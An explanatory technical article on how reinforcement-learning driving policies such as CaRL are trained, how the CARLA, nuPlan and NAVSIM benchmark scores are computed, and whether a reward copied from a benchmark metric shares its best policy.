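# Tuning a driving policy's reward to one benchmark score: gains, costs and transfer

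## Driving policies, simulators and scores

A driving policy is a trained model that uses what a car observes to decide how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake. One way to produce such a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator by trial and error and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high number, called the reward. After training, researchers compare policies on a benchmark, a fixed set of driving tasks with a formula, called the metric, that scores each drive. The reward and the metric are separate formulas, usually written by different people, but a researcher can rewrite the reward to resemble the metric.

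In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained their planner, also called CaRL, with a reward that they used almost unchanged in two simulators. They then trained it again with a reward that copies the scoring formula of one benchmark, nuPlan. The second version scored higher on nuPlan, but they still advise against its reward for general use. The explanation depends on how reinforcement learning works and on what each simulator leaves out.

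### Learning to drive by trial and error

In a simple example, a policy must drive a simulated car one kilometre through a town. Ten times a second, it receives a description of the scene (the road, the route, the other cars and its own speed) and outputs an action, which consists of a steering value and an acceleration. The simulator then advances the scene by a tenth of a second and returns a reward, which in this example is the percentage of the route covered in that step. At 36 km/h, the car covers one metre per step and earns 0.1. The whole drive is an episode, which ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The sum of the rewards over the episode is the return, which is 100 if the car arrives and 40 if it crashes after 400 metres. Because training tries to maximise the return, a policy can learn to stop at a red light and earn nothing for half a minute, since a crash there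 could lose it the reward for the remaining 600 metres.

In practice the sum gives less weight to later rewards. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that training maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The far future is hard to predict, and returns that depend on it are noisy. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that discounting makes learning easier but introduces some bias into what the policy learns. They mention 0.99 as a common starting value for the discount factor, and CaRL uses it too. At ten steps a second, this gives a reward ten seconds away 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away about 0.25%. Discounting also favours faster driving, since a metre covered now earns more than the same metre covered later. For this reason Jaeger and colleagues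 left out any separate bonus for arriving sooner.

CaRL learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains its purpose as making the largest improvement that the current data allow without a step so big that performance collapses. The policy outputs probabilities rather than one fixed action, so it tries different things, and several copies of the simulator run it in parallel and store what happened. A second network predicts the return from each situation. The difference between what an action led to and this prediction is the action's advantage, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, but only within limits. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its probability at the time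 of the drive, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the given range. With ε = 0.2, a good action brings no further gain once it is 20% more probable than before. The limit matters a great deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

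PPO splits the stored steps into mini-batches and computes one adjustment of the network from each. It goes through the whole set a few times, then discards the data and collects more with the updated policy. In CaRL's largest CARLA run, 128 simulators recorded 512 steps each, or 65,536 in all. Splitting these into four mini-batches of 16,384 and making three passes gave twelve adjustments per round. A larger mini-batch gives a steadier estimate of which way to adjust the network because it averages over more driving. It also lets more machines collect data in parallel.

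The main alternative is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded choices of an expert, often a human driver, and nobody has to write a reward. When the model drives on its own, a small error puts the car slightly off the expert's path, in a situation the recordings hardly cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, compared an imitation-trained planner, UrbanDriver, with a simple rule-based one in two tests. In the open-loop test, the car keeps following the recording, and the score depends on how close the planned path comes to the human's. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 out of 1 and the rule-based planner 0.30. In the closed-loop test, the car goes where the planner sends it, and UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the rule-based planner 0.73. The order of the two planners reversed,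 though the size of UrbanDriver's drop means little because the two tests use different formulas.

The main advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation learning is that the policy learns from the consequences of its own errors. But it needs a simulator to make those errors in and a reward that someone has to design.

### Four simulators

CARLA simulates whole towns in three dimensions on a video-game engine. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released it as open-source software in *CARLA* and used it to compare a conventional modular system with imitation learning and reinforcement learning. On CARLA's public leaderboard, cars follow predefined routes in sunshine, rain, fog or darkness and meet staged hazards. ScenarioRunner's *List of Supported Scenarios* includes a cyclist who suddenly rides into the car's path, and CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* includes a left turn across oncoming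 traffic.

Jaeger and colleagues tested on the longest6 v2 benchmark, which has 36 routes of one to two kilometres with 5 to 21 hazards each. The leaderboard's own validation routes are about ten kilometres long, with roughly 90 hazards each. CARLA's metric is the Driving Score (DS), the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The leaderboard changed how it treats infractions in March 2025, with version 2.1, and CARLA recommends against comparing the new scores with those from version 2.0, which the CaRL results use.

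nuPlan starts from real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and wrote software that labels the movements of the surrounding road users and the state of the traffic lights. A test scene begins at one moment of a recording and lasts 15 seconds, in a flat bird's-eye view on a real map. This is far cheaper to compute than CARLA and closer to everyday driving, though it contains fewer emergencies. Many papers report results on Val14, a selection of 1,118 such scenes. The metric is the closed-loop score (CLS), a weighted average of driving qualities that a serious failure such as a crash can bring down to zero. In their experiments on both simulators, Jaeger and colleagues gave the policy the true positions of everything around it, so their scores measure planning and not the ability to make sense of camera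 images.

NAVSIM does test driving from camera images. It takes nuPlan's recordings and shows the model real sensor data from a single moment. The model plans a path for the next four seconds and cannot revise it. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents this as a middle ground between comparing paths with a human's and simulating a full drive. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car that merely held its speed and heading scored 79% on the raw data. The benchmark therefore leaves out easy scenes, along with those that have faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the same car scored 22% and the human driver 95%. *BLUE* (2026) points out that a four-second test cannot capture errors that build up over a longer drive. NAVSIM's metric, PDMS, closely resembles nuPlan's. Version 2 replaces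 it with a longer formula, EPDMS, which is used in current work such as *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026).

Waymax is a simulator roughly like nuPlan, but built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, and it can run on graphics processors for speed. Jaeger and colleagues decided not to use it. The public Waymo data lack the route information that a policy needs to know where to go, so several groups supplied the human driver's path as the route. That path can reveal which lane to drive in, or even the exact line to steer. Interpreting a high Waymax score therefore requires knowing what the policy received as its route.

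### Traffic that reacts and traffic that does not

In non-reactive traffic, also called log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. If the policy's car brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it. In reactive traffic, simulated cars start from the recorded positions and speeds but then respond to the policy's car. In nuPlan, only vehicles react. Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both modes because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

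One of CaRL's comparisons suggests that the reactive mode may not be the more realistic one. Jaeger and colleagues sent the car along the human driver's recorded path through the Val14 scenes. It scored 93.5 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic but only 80.3 in reactive traffic, where the other cars no longer move as they did in the recording and a car replaying a fixed path cannot give way to them. The score of Diffusion Planner, a recent model trained by imitation, also fell, from 89.6 to 82.7.

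Most reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

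Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, and s\* is the driver's desired gap. This gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀ for standing traffic, the speed multiplied by a following time T, and a term that grows as the car closes in on the one ahead, in which b is a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term in the brackets is zero, and with δ = 4, the value Treiber and colleagues chose, a car at half its desired speed still accelerates at 94% of the maximum. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and cancels the tendency to accelerate, and at smaller gaps the car brakes. The rule doesn't cover steering, so nuPlan's IDM cars keep to the centre line of their lane.

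Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, object that IDM cars are all alike, predictable and cooperative, and that a policy trained among them may learn the quirks of a single formula. Karnchanachari and colleagues had a similar worry about their own results, because the rule-based planner that did best in their closed-loop tests was itself an IDM planner driving among IDM cars. A score in reactive traffic partly measures how well a policy interacts with IDM cars.

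### Two kinds of reward

A general-purpose reward is designed to produce good behaviour in more than one simulator, without being fitted to one benchmark's weights. A metric-tuned reward has terms and weights chosen to raise one benchmark's score. For example, if the metric weights progress and comfort 5 to 2, the reward does too. The two types can overlap. CaRL's general-purpose reward has much in common with CARLA's Driving Score, although it also worked on nuPlan with one small addition.

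Researchers may want the second kind because they compete on benchmarks. NAVSIM's first contest, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams. A published metric also sets how to weigh objectives against each other. Without one, a researcher who adds up separate rewards for speed, position and comfort must decide how much comfort a metre of progress is worth.

Reinforcement learning also suits the job unusually well. Ordinary supervised training needs an objective that changes gradually with the model's output, because those changes show which small adjustments would help. A term that is 0 after a crash and 1 otherwise doesn't show this, because almost every small adjustment leaves it unchanged. Reinforcement learning needs only the objective's value, which Jaeger and Geiger count among its key advantages, so it can train a policy on a formula full of pass-or-fail terms.

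Training a driving policy directly on the benchmark score seems to avoid spending effort on anything that won't be measured. Jaeger and Geiger warn in their tutorial, however, that a formula may be only a proxy for the goal behind it, and that people should also look at how the trained model behaves. There is also a practical difficulty, because a metric ranks policies that can already drive, whereas a reward has to train one that can't yet. Mathematics and experiments are needed to determine whether one formula can do both, and whether a policy trained on it still drives well in a different simulator.

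## What the published scores reward and what they leave out

To fit a reward to a metric, a researcher needs to know exactly how the metric defines each term. The CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM metrics all multiply a measure of how well the car drove by penalties for serious faults. They differ considerably in which faults count as serious, and some faults don't count at all.

### CARLA's Driving Score

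For a single route,

DS = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completed and P is a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The benchmark score is the average of DS over all routes. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, which the CaRL results use, P is a product:

P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × p₃^n₃ × …

Here n₁ is the number of infractions of the first type and p₁ is the factor for that type, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, for example. Version 2.1 keeps R but has a different penalty factor:

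P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ + …).

The coefficients c come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. For a single infraction the two versions nearly agree, but they move apart as infractions add up:

| Infraction | p (2.0) | c (2.1) | P after one (2.0 / 2.1) | P after three (2.0 / 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.25 |
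| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.45 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle carries the same penalty as running a red light, and so does getting stuck in a staged hazard for four minutes. Driving much slower than the surrounding traffic can incur the same penalty in each quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road earns no credit. If the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for three minutes, the drive ends and R keeps its current value. CARLA changed the formula because teams had found that a car could score higher under the old one by stopping partway.

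Multiplying the penalties also makes high scores much harder to get on long routes than on short ones. Think2Drive, an earlier paper, reports that its planner handles 84% of CARLA's staged hazards. Jaeger and colleagues calculated that on routes with 90 hazards each, such a planner would commit about 14 infractions per route and average a DS of 0.6 out of 100, even if it completed every route. Under the version 2.1 formula, 14 infractions of the same typical severity would still leave about 12 points.

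Even two results labelled DS may come from different formulas. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, multiplies penalties as version 2.0 does, but its own protocol moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure and allows the car more time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for the model Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

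DS has no term for comfort, near misses or speeding. In one experiment, Jaeger and colleagues restricted their policy's action distribution so that it would choose full throttle or full braking less often. DS was 41 both before and after the change, even though the ride may have become smoother.

CARLA also counts a rear-end collision against the car in front. One of CaRL's two main kinds of failure there occurs in a staged hazard, when another car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL from behind. CaRL accelerates, but too slowly to get out of the way. Version 2.0 deducts 40% of the score for this, though a human judge might call it bad luck.

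### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan's metric has four multipliers and four weighted terms. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set them out clearly. For one scene,

CLS = 100 × NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SC + 2·C) / 16,

and the benchmark score is the average over all scenes. Every term lies between 0 and 1. The exact thresholds are in Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the documentation from the company that runs the benchmark:

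- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 after a single collision with an object such as a traffic cone. A second object makes it 0.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car goes more than 30 centimetres outside the drivable area.
- DDC (driving direction compliance) drops to 0.5 if the car moves more than 2 metres against the traffic within one second, and to 0 beyond 6 metres.
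- MP (making progress) is 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the distance that the recorded human covered.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever less than 0.95 seconds from hitting something, assuming that both keep their speed and heading.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's distance along the route divided by the human's, with a maximum of 1. Jaeger and colleagues call it route completion.
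- SC (speed-limit compliance) falls steadily with the average excess over the limit and reaches 0 at 2.23 m/s, or 5 miles per hour.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car ever exceeds one of several limits on acceleration, turning and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The limit for braking is 4.05 m/s².

(Motional's summary table prints a weight of 5 beside driving direction, but the text around it treats driving direction as a multiplier, as Dauner and colleagues do.)

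The weights determine how much each fault counts relative to the others. A car loses 12.5 points (2/16 of the total) for failing the comfort test, and the same amount for covering 40% less distance than the human or driving 1.1 m/s over the limit for the whole scene. Comfort and time to collision are all-or-nothing, so the first hard braking loses 12.5 points and any more in the same scene lower the score no further. The score also drops sharply when progress falls below 20% of the human's distance. A car that covers 21% and does nothing else wrong scores 75, while one that covers 19% scores 0.

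The rules on fault are more lenient than CARLA's. Motional holds the car responsible if it hits something stationary or runs into a moving vehicle with its front bumper. A sideways collision counts only if the car was not fully inside one lane, for instance during a lane change. There is no penalty if the car is standing still or is hit from behind. This makes sense in non-reactive traffic, where the vehicle behind cannot brake. The rules still don't remove every unfair collision. Dauner and colleagues point out that the simulator contains only the objects visible to the recording car, so if the policy's car takes a different path, a vehicle can suddenly appear in front of it.

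The largest gap in CLS is that it has no term for red lights or stop signs. Jaeger and colleagues explain that penalties for them would be hard to add, because the human drivers in the recordings regularly appear to drive over a red light or through a stop-sign zone. Some of these cases are labelling errors, and in others the driver really did it. A policy that followed the human would therefore be penalized.

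### The same drive under both formulas

Suppose that a car has 15 seconds to drive 150 metres through a junction, as a human did in the recording. It covers the whole distance in its own lane and within the speed limit. On the way it runs a red light and brakes once at 5 m/s², and near the end another car runs into it from behind. If CARLA's formula treats these 150 metres as a full route, the scores are:

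- DS, version 2.0: 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42
- DS, version 2.1: 100 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70) = 47.6
- CLS: 100 × (5 + 5 + 4 + 0) / 16 = 87.5

The two faults that reduce DS do not affect CLS, and the braking that reduces CLS does not affect DS. If the car ran into a moving vehicle ahead instead of being hit from behind, DS would stay at 42, because its formula applies the same factor to any collision with a vehicle. CLS would fall from 87.5 to 0.

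A policy trained on a reward copied from CLS would therefore learn to avoid cross traffic at a junction, but would have no separate incentive to wait for the light. With a reward copied from DS, it would learn to wait but not to brake gently.

### NAVSIM's two formulas

PDMS, the metric of NAVSIM's first version, uses a subset of nuPlan's terms:

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

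PDMS lacks some of the terms in CLS because it began as the internal scoring function of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner for nuPlan. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds and picks the one with the best score. To score them, Dauner and colleagues wrote a fast approximation of CLS. They left out the speed limit because all the candidates already kept to it, and the minimum-progress test because a planner on the road has no record of how far a human would have gone. *NAVSIM* turned this function into a benchmark metric and dropped its term for driving direction. Unlike PDM-Closed's candidates, a learned model may well exceed the speed limit, and PDMS does not penalize that.

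PDMS measures progress differently, though, which limits the incentive to speed. It divides the car's distance by the distance that PDM-Closed could safely cover and again caps the result at 1, so going further than PDM-Closed earns nothing extra. The exact weights seem to matter little for ranking models, since the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM contest would have kept their places with equal weights for all three terms.

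The second version, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced, has the longer formula

EPDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the new terms. TLC is 0 after a traffic-light violation. LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at junctions. HC and EC replace the old comfort term. EC compares the plans that a model makes at successive moments, and is 0 if their accelerations or jerks differ too much. Side by side, the three related metrics look like this:

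| | CLS | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Leaving the drivable area | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Driving against traffic | multiplier | – | multiplier |
| Traffic lights | – | – | multiplier |
| Minimum progress | multiplier | – | – |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 4 | – | – |
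| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Lane keeping | – | – | 2 |

EPDMS also deals with the problem that kept traffic lights out of nuPlan's score. If the recorded human scores 0 on a term, a filter sets that term to 1 for the model, whatever the model does. This removes many false alarms, such as those from a mislabelled light. But if the human really did run a red light, the model can run it too without a penalty on that term. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a human in Las Vegas turning left against the signal and another in Singapore driving in the oncoming lane.

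Published EPDMS results are not all calculated the same way. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the filter in the official code, and marks the earlier ones with an asterisk. The test set also makes a difference. On the standard set, navtest, the model makes one plan per scene. On the harder navhard set, it also plans from several synthetic scenes that start near the end of its first plan. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the combined score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the later scores, with more weight on starting points closer to where the car ended up. A model that scores 0.9 on the first plan and averages 0.8 on the rest gets 0.72, so a model's navhard score will usually be much lower than its navtest score.

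*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that NAVSIM computes all these metrics by multiplying the terms within each scene and then averaging over scenes, so the total cannot be recovered from the average of each term. For the same number of faults, a policy scores better if they occur in the same scene. Suppose a car drives two scenes, collides once and leaves the road once. NC and DAC each average 0.5. If both faults happen in the same scene, the other scene can still earn full marks and the total can reach 50. If they happen in different scenes, the total is 0.

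### What a human score means

Papers often print the recorded human's score as a reference, but it isn't the highest score possible. On Val14 in non-reactive traffic, the human scores 93.5, and part of the shortfall comes from the controller. Most nuPlan planners output a path, and the controller is the software that works out the steering and acceleration needed to make the simulated car follow it. The standard controller follows the path imprecisely. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced it with a more accurate but slower one, the human's score rose to 96.2, and when they placed the car on the recorded path at every step, it rose to 96.4. The replayed car left the drivable area in about 2% of scenes with the standard controller and about 0.5% with the more accurate one.

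CaRL outputs steering and acceleration directly and doesn't use this controller. A planner that does this could score 94 and seem to beat the human, but still score more than two points below the human's actual drive.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that scores slightly above 96.4 may be possible. The human's weakest term is the speed limit, at 95.9, and almost every planner they tested does better on it. Dauner and colleagues explain that 100 is practically out of reach because the human often speeds and the benchmark measures progress relative to the human. For example, if the human drives at 11 m/s where the limit is 10, a planner that keeps up loses 11.2 points for speeding, and a planner that obeys the limit loses 2.8 points for lack of progress.

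The recording of human driving scores 80.3 in reactive traffic, and even perfect tracking raises that only to 82.0. With the standard controller, the collision term falls from 98.8 in non-reactive traffic to 85.6 in reactive traffic, and the time-to-collision term falls from 94.3 to 79.8. The other terms don't change. CaRL, with its general-purpose reward, scores 90.6 in reactive traffic, and the rule-based PDM-Closed scores 92.1. These scores don't show that either drives better than a human, because no human drove in that traffic and a recording cannot give way. The recording's non-reactive score is more informative, mainly as a check on the benchmark, because it shows how many points ordinary driving loses to labelling errors, the controller and rules that people routinely bend.

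NAVSIM's human reference has a different bias, because its designers used the human's score to choose scenes. To discard faulty labels, *NAVSIM* left out every scene in which the human scored below 80, which also removed scenes with bad human driving. This filter and the removal of easy scenes together raised the human's average score from 91 to 95.

Lian and colleagues break the human's navtest score of 94.7 down by term. Collisions, drivable area and time to collision all score 100 and comfort scores 99.6, but progress scores only 87.4. On nuPlan, where the human sets the standard for progress, the same term is about 99. Human drivers lose about five points on NAVSIM mainly because they don't go as far in four seconds as PDM-Closed, the planner that defines full progress. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that PDM-Closed itself scores only 89.1.

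Lian and colleagues report a human EPDMS of 90.3. If the filter were applied to the human's own drive, it would excuse every term on which the human scored 0, and the score would be about 96. The 90.3 must therefore include penalties for faults that would be excused in a model, so comparing it directly with a model's EPDMS makes the model look better than it should.

Even in a fair comparison, two drivers can get nearly the same total score by driving differently. *Driving on Registers* presents DrivoR, a camera-based model whose best version scores 94.6 in PDMS, against the human's 94.7. That version sometimes collides or leaves the road, which the human never did, but it makes up the lost points by covering more distance.

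## Whether a reward and a metric can share the same best policy

Ordinary supervised training cannot learn from the pass-or-fail terms in a driving metric, so it usually minimises a smooth formula in place of the metric, called a surrogate loss.

In image classification, for example, suppose a network gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.30 and a wrong label 0.45. Raising 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. It falls from 1.20 to 1.17, so training can use it to improve the network even when accuracy stays the same.

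A surrogate can also give a better score to the less accurate network. For example, suppose two networks each classify two pictures, with two possible labels per picture. A network that gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51 gets both right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. A network that gives them 0.99 and 0.45 gets only one right but has a lower, and therefore better, cross-entropy of 0.40.

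To illustrate training on the metric itself, Jaeger and Geiger trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Each picture was a one-step episode, the chosen label was the action, and the reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. The network learned to predict each label's reward by minimising squared error, then chose the label with the highest prediction. It reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained with cross-entropy.

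This is weak evidence for training on the metric. The gap is 0.3 points on one dataset, the two runs used different learning rates, and Jaeger and Geiger warn that the method may not compete on every classification task. They also show that cross-entropy can be derived from the accuracy reward. If a network samples labels from its predicted probabilities, its expected reward on a picture is the probability it gives the correct label. Cross-entropy training maximizes the logarithm of that probability, and both are highest when the probability is 1. The two objectives therefore have the same best network, provided that some network can be certain and right about every training picture. Otherwise their best networks can differ, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes very heavily.

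### What has to match

Let S(π) be the average score of a policy π on the benchmark and G(π) its average return in training. The reward and the metric share an optimum if every policy with the highest possible G also has the highest possible S.

A policy can maximize the reward without maximizing the metric. Suppose a reward counts only progress along the route, and a car finishes its route 12 seconds into a 15-second nuPlan scene, then crashes. It has the same return as a car that finished and stayed safe, but its closed-loop score is 0. Jaeger and colleagues had this problem on nuPlan, where their planner drove aggressively, so they added a constant reward for every step the car survives.

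Two stronger properties are easy to confuse with a shared optimum. A reward ranks all policies as the metric does if G(π) is higher than G(π′) exactly when S(π) is higher than S(π′). It equals the metric up to scale if

G(π) = a · S(π) + b, with a > 0,

for every policy. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two numbers is larger, so equality up to scale guarantees the same ranking, and the same ranking guarantees a shared optimum. Neither step works in reverse, as three invented policies show:

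| Policy | Score | Return: equal up to scale | Return: same ranking only | Return: shared optimum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Timid | 70 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reckless | 20 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Ranking individual drives correctly does not guarantee any of these properties, because training maximises the average return. Suppose the return is the square of the score, divided by 100. A drive with a higher score still has a higher return. But a policy that scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise has an average return of 50, while one that always scores 60 has an average return of 36. Maximising average return therefore selects the first policy, even though its average score is 50 and the second policy's is 60.

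*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) builds on a classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If two numerical scales rank all gambles over outcomes in the same order by their averages, one scale is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So a reward that ranks every possible mixture of drives in the same order as the metric must be a positive multiple of the metric plus a constant.

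Sharing a best policy is a much weaker requirement, and it is easy to prove when a perfect drive is possible. If some policy always achieves the maximum under both formulas, and only perfect drives earn the maximum return, then the best policies under the reward are also the best under the metric. Jaeger and colleagues use this argument for CaRL's reward and CARLA's Driving Score, because completing a route without infractions earns the most under both.

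The argument fails when no policy can drive the route perfectly. Suppose no car can get past a hazard halfway along a CARLA route without hitting a vehicle. Under the version 2.0 formula, a car that hits the vehicle and drives on to the end scores 60, while one that stops permanently before the hazard scores at most 50. A reward that counts progress and ends the episode at a collision gives both cars 50. Any extra collision penalty then makes stopping the better choice under the reward, although driving on earns the higher benchmark score. Even when the reward and the metric share the same best policy, they may rank the imperfect policies that training produces differently, so this needs a separate check.

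### Three ways to build a matching reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but a benchmark gives only one score per drive. The simplest solution is to set the reward to zero at every step except the last, where it equals the full score. If a nuPlan scene of 150 steps ends with a closed-loop score of 87.5, the policy receives 149 zeros and then 87.5. Without discounting, the return equals the score on every drive, which is the strongest kind of match between a reward and a metric.

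The disadvantage is that the policy has to learn from one number which of 150 actions mattered. Jaeger and Geiger describe an untrained chess program that plays against a grandmaster-level opponent and receives a reward only at the end. It loses every game, so all its moves look equally bad. A driving policy that crashes in every nuPlan scene early in training has the same problem, because it always scores 0.

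A second construction spreads the score over the drive by rewarding its change at each step. Let M₀ be the score before the drive begins and Mₜ the score that the drive would get if it ended after step t. The reward is

rₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁.

The sum adds and subtracts each intermediate score once, leaving the final score minus M₀. M₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so the return again equals the metric up to scale and this offset. Bowling and colleagues use the same method to turn any value assigned to a whole history into step-by-step rewards.

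For example, a car on a CARLA route covers 40% of the distance, runs a red light and then drives to the end. Under the version 2.0 formula, its score rises from 0 to 40, drops to 28 when the red-light penalty multiplies it by 0.70, and then rises to 70. The rewards are +40, −12 and +42, which add up to 70. If the car runs the light at 90% of the route instead, the rewards are +90, −27 and +7, which also add up to 70.

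This gives feedback much earlier but keeps any jumps in the metric. Under nuPlan's minimum-progress rule, a faultless car would get no points until it had covered 20% of the human's distance. It would then get 75 points in a single step and the other 25 over the rest of the distance.

The third construction suits a metric that fails a whole scene for one violation, as nuPlan does with comfort after a single hard braking. A penalty that lasts only for the step in which the car brakes would be far too weak, so the penalty stays in force until the episode ends. Suppose that a drive has ten steps worth 10 points each, and that the metric halves the total score after any violation. The penalty in the reward halves what each affected step earns:

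| First violation | Metric | Return, penalty for one step | Return, penalty until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Step 1 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| Step 3 | 50 | 95 | 60 |
| Step 9 | 50 | 95 | 90 |

The lasting penalty matches the metric for an early violation but is much too small for a late one. The optimum is still the same if a clean drive worth 100 is possible. But if the car could gain 15 points by braking hard in step 9, doing so would score higher under the reward but not under the metric. An exact match also requires subtracting half of what the car earned before the violation, which the reward for changes in score does automatically. For a violation in step 9, this would remove 40 of the first 80 points and bring the total to 50.

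### Why the state must record the violation

A lasting penalty also changes what the state has to contain. Suppose two cars are at the same place, at the same speed and in the same traffic, but one braked too hard eight seconds ago. The next step is worth 5 points to the car that braked too hard and 10 to the other. A reward that depends only on the present scene and the action cannot produce both numbers. Jaeger and Geiger explain that the reward is well defined only if the state contains everything relevant about the past, a condition called the Markov property. Here, it is enough to add one yes-or-no entry that records whether a violation has occurred.

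The record of earlier violations can also affect the best way to drive. nuPlan deducts points for comfort only once per scene, so a policy that maximises the score should brake more freely after its first comfort violation. A policy can't adjust its braking this way if its inputs don't show whether a violation has already occurred.

CaRL falls between these cases. On nuPlan, its penalties for discomfort and for a short time to collision last until the episode ends. Jaeger and colleagues give the remaining duration of both penalties to the network that predicts returns, but not to the policy, because they consider this information unnecessary for driving. In a CARLA test, adding these and several other inputs to the prediction network made no clear difference (the Driving Score was 41 with them and 42 without). Leaving this information out of the policy's inputs matters only after a violation,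 because a policy that never commits one doesn't need it.

### What discounting changes

These constructions assume that training adds up all rewards at full value. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value (0.99³⁰⁰). Suppose a manoeuvre gains one point now and leads to a loss of 12 points 30 seconds later. The net effect on the metric is a loss of 11 points, but in the discounted return the later loss shrinks to about 0.6 points, so the manoeuvre looks worthwhile.

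The damage from discounting depends on whether all episodes have the same length. If every nuPlan scene runs for its full 15 seconds, discounting multiplies a score given at the end by about 0.22 for every policy, so the return is still proportional to the metric. On CARLA, drives end at different times. Finishing three seconds sooner raises the discounted value of a final score by 35%, so a drive that scores 75 would earn a higher return than a perfect one that takes three seconds longer.

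Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would preserve 74% of a reward 30 seconds away, but would make returns noisier. Jaeger and Geiger note that discounting doesn't always make learning easier. In a chess game with a reward only at the end, its only effect is to favour quick wins.

### Adding rewards without moving the optimum

Researchers often add rewards to guide a policy that would otherwise learn too slowly, a practice called reward shaping. A chess program might earn points for capturing pieces and lose points when its own are captured. It might then learn to collect pieces at the expense of winning.

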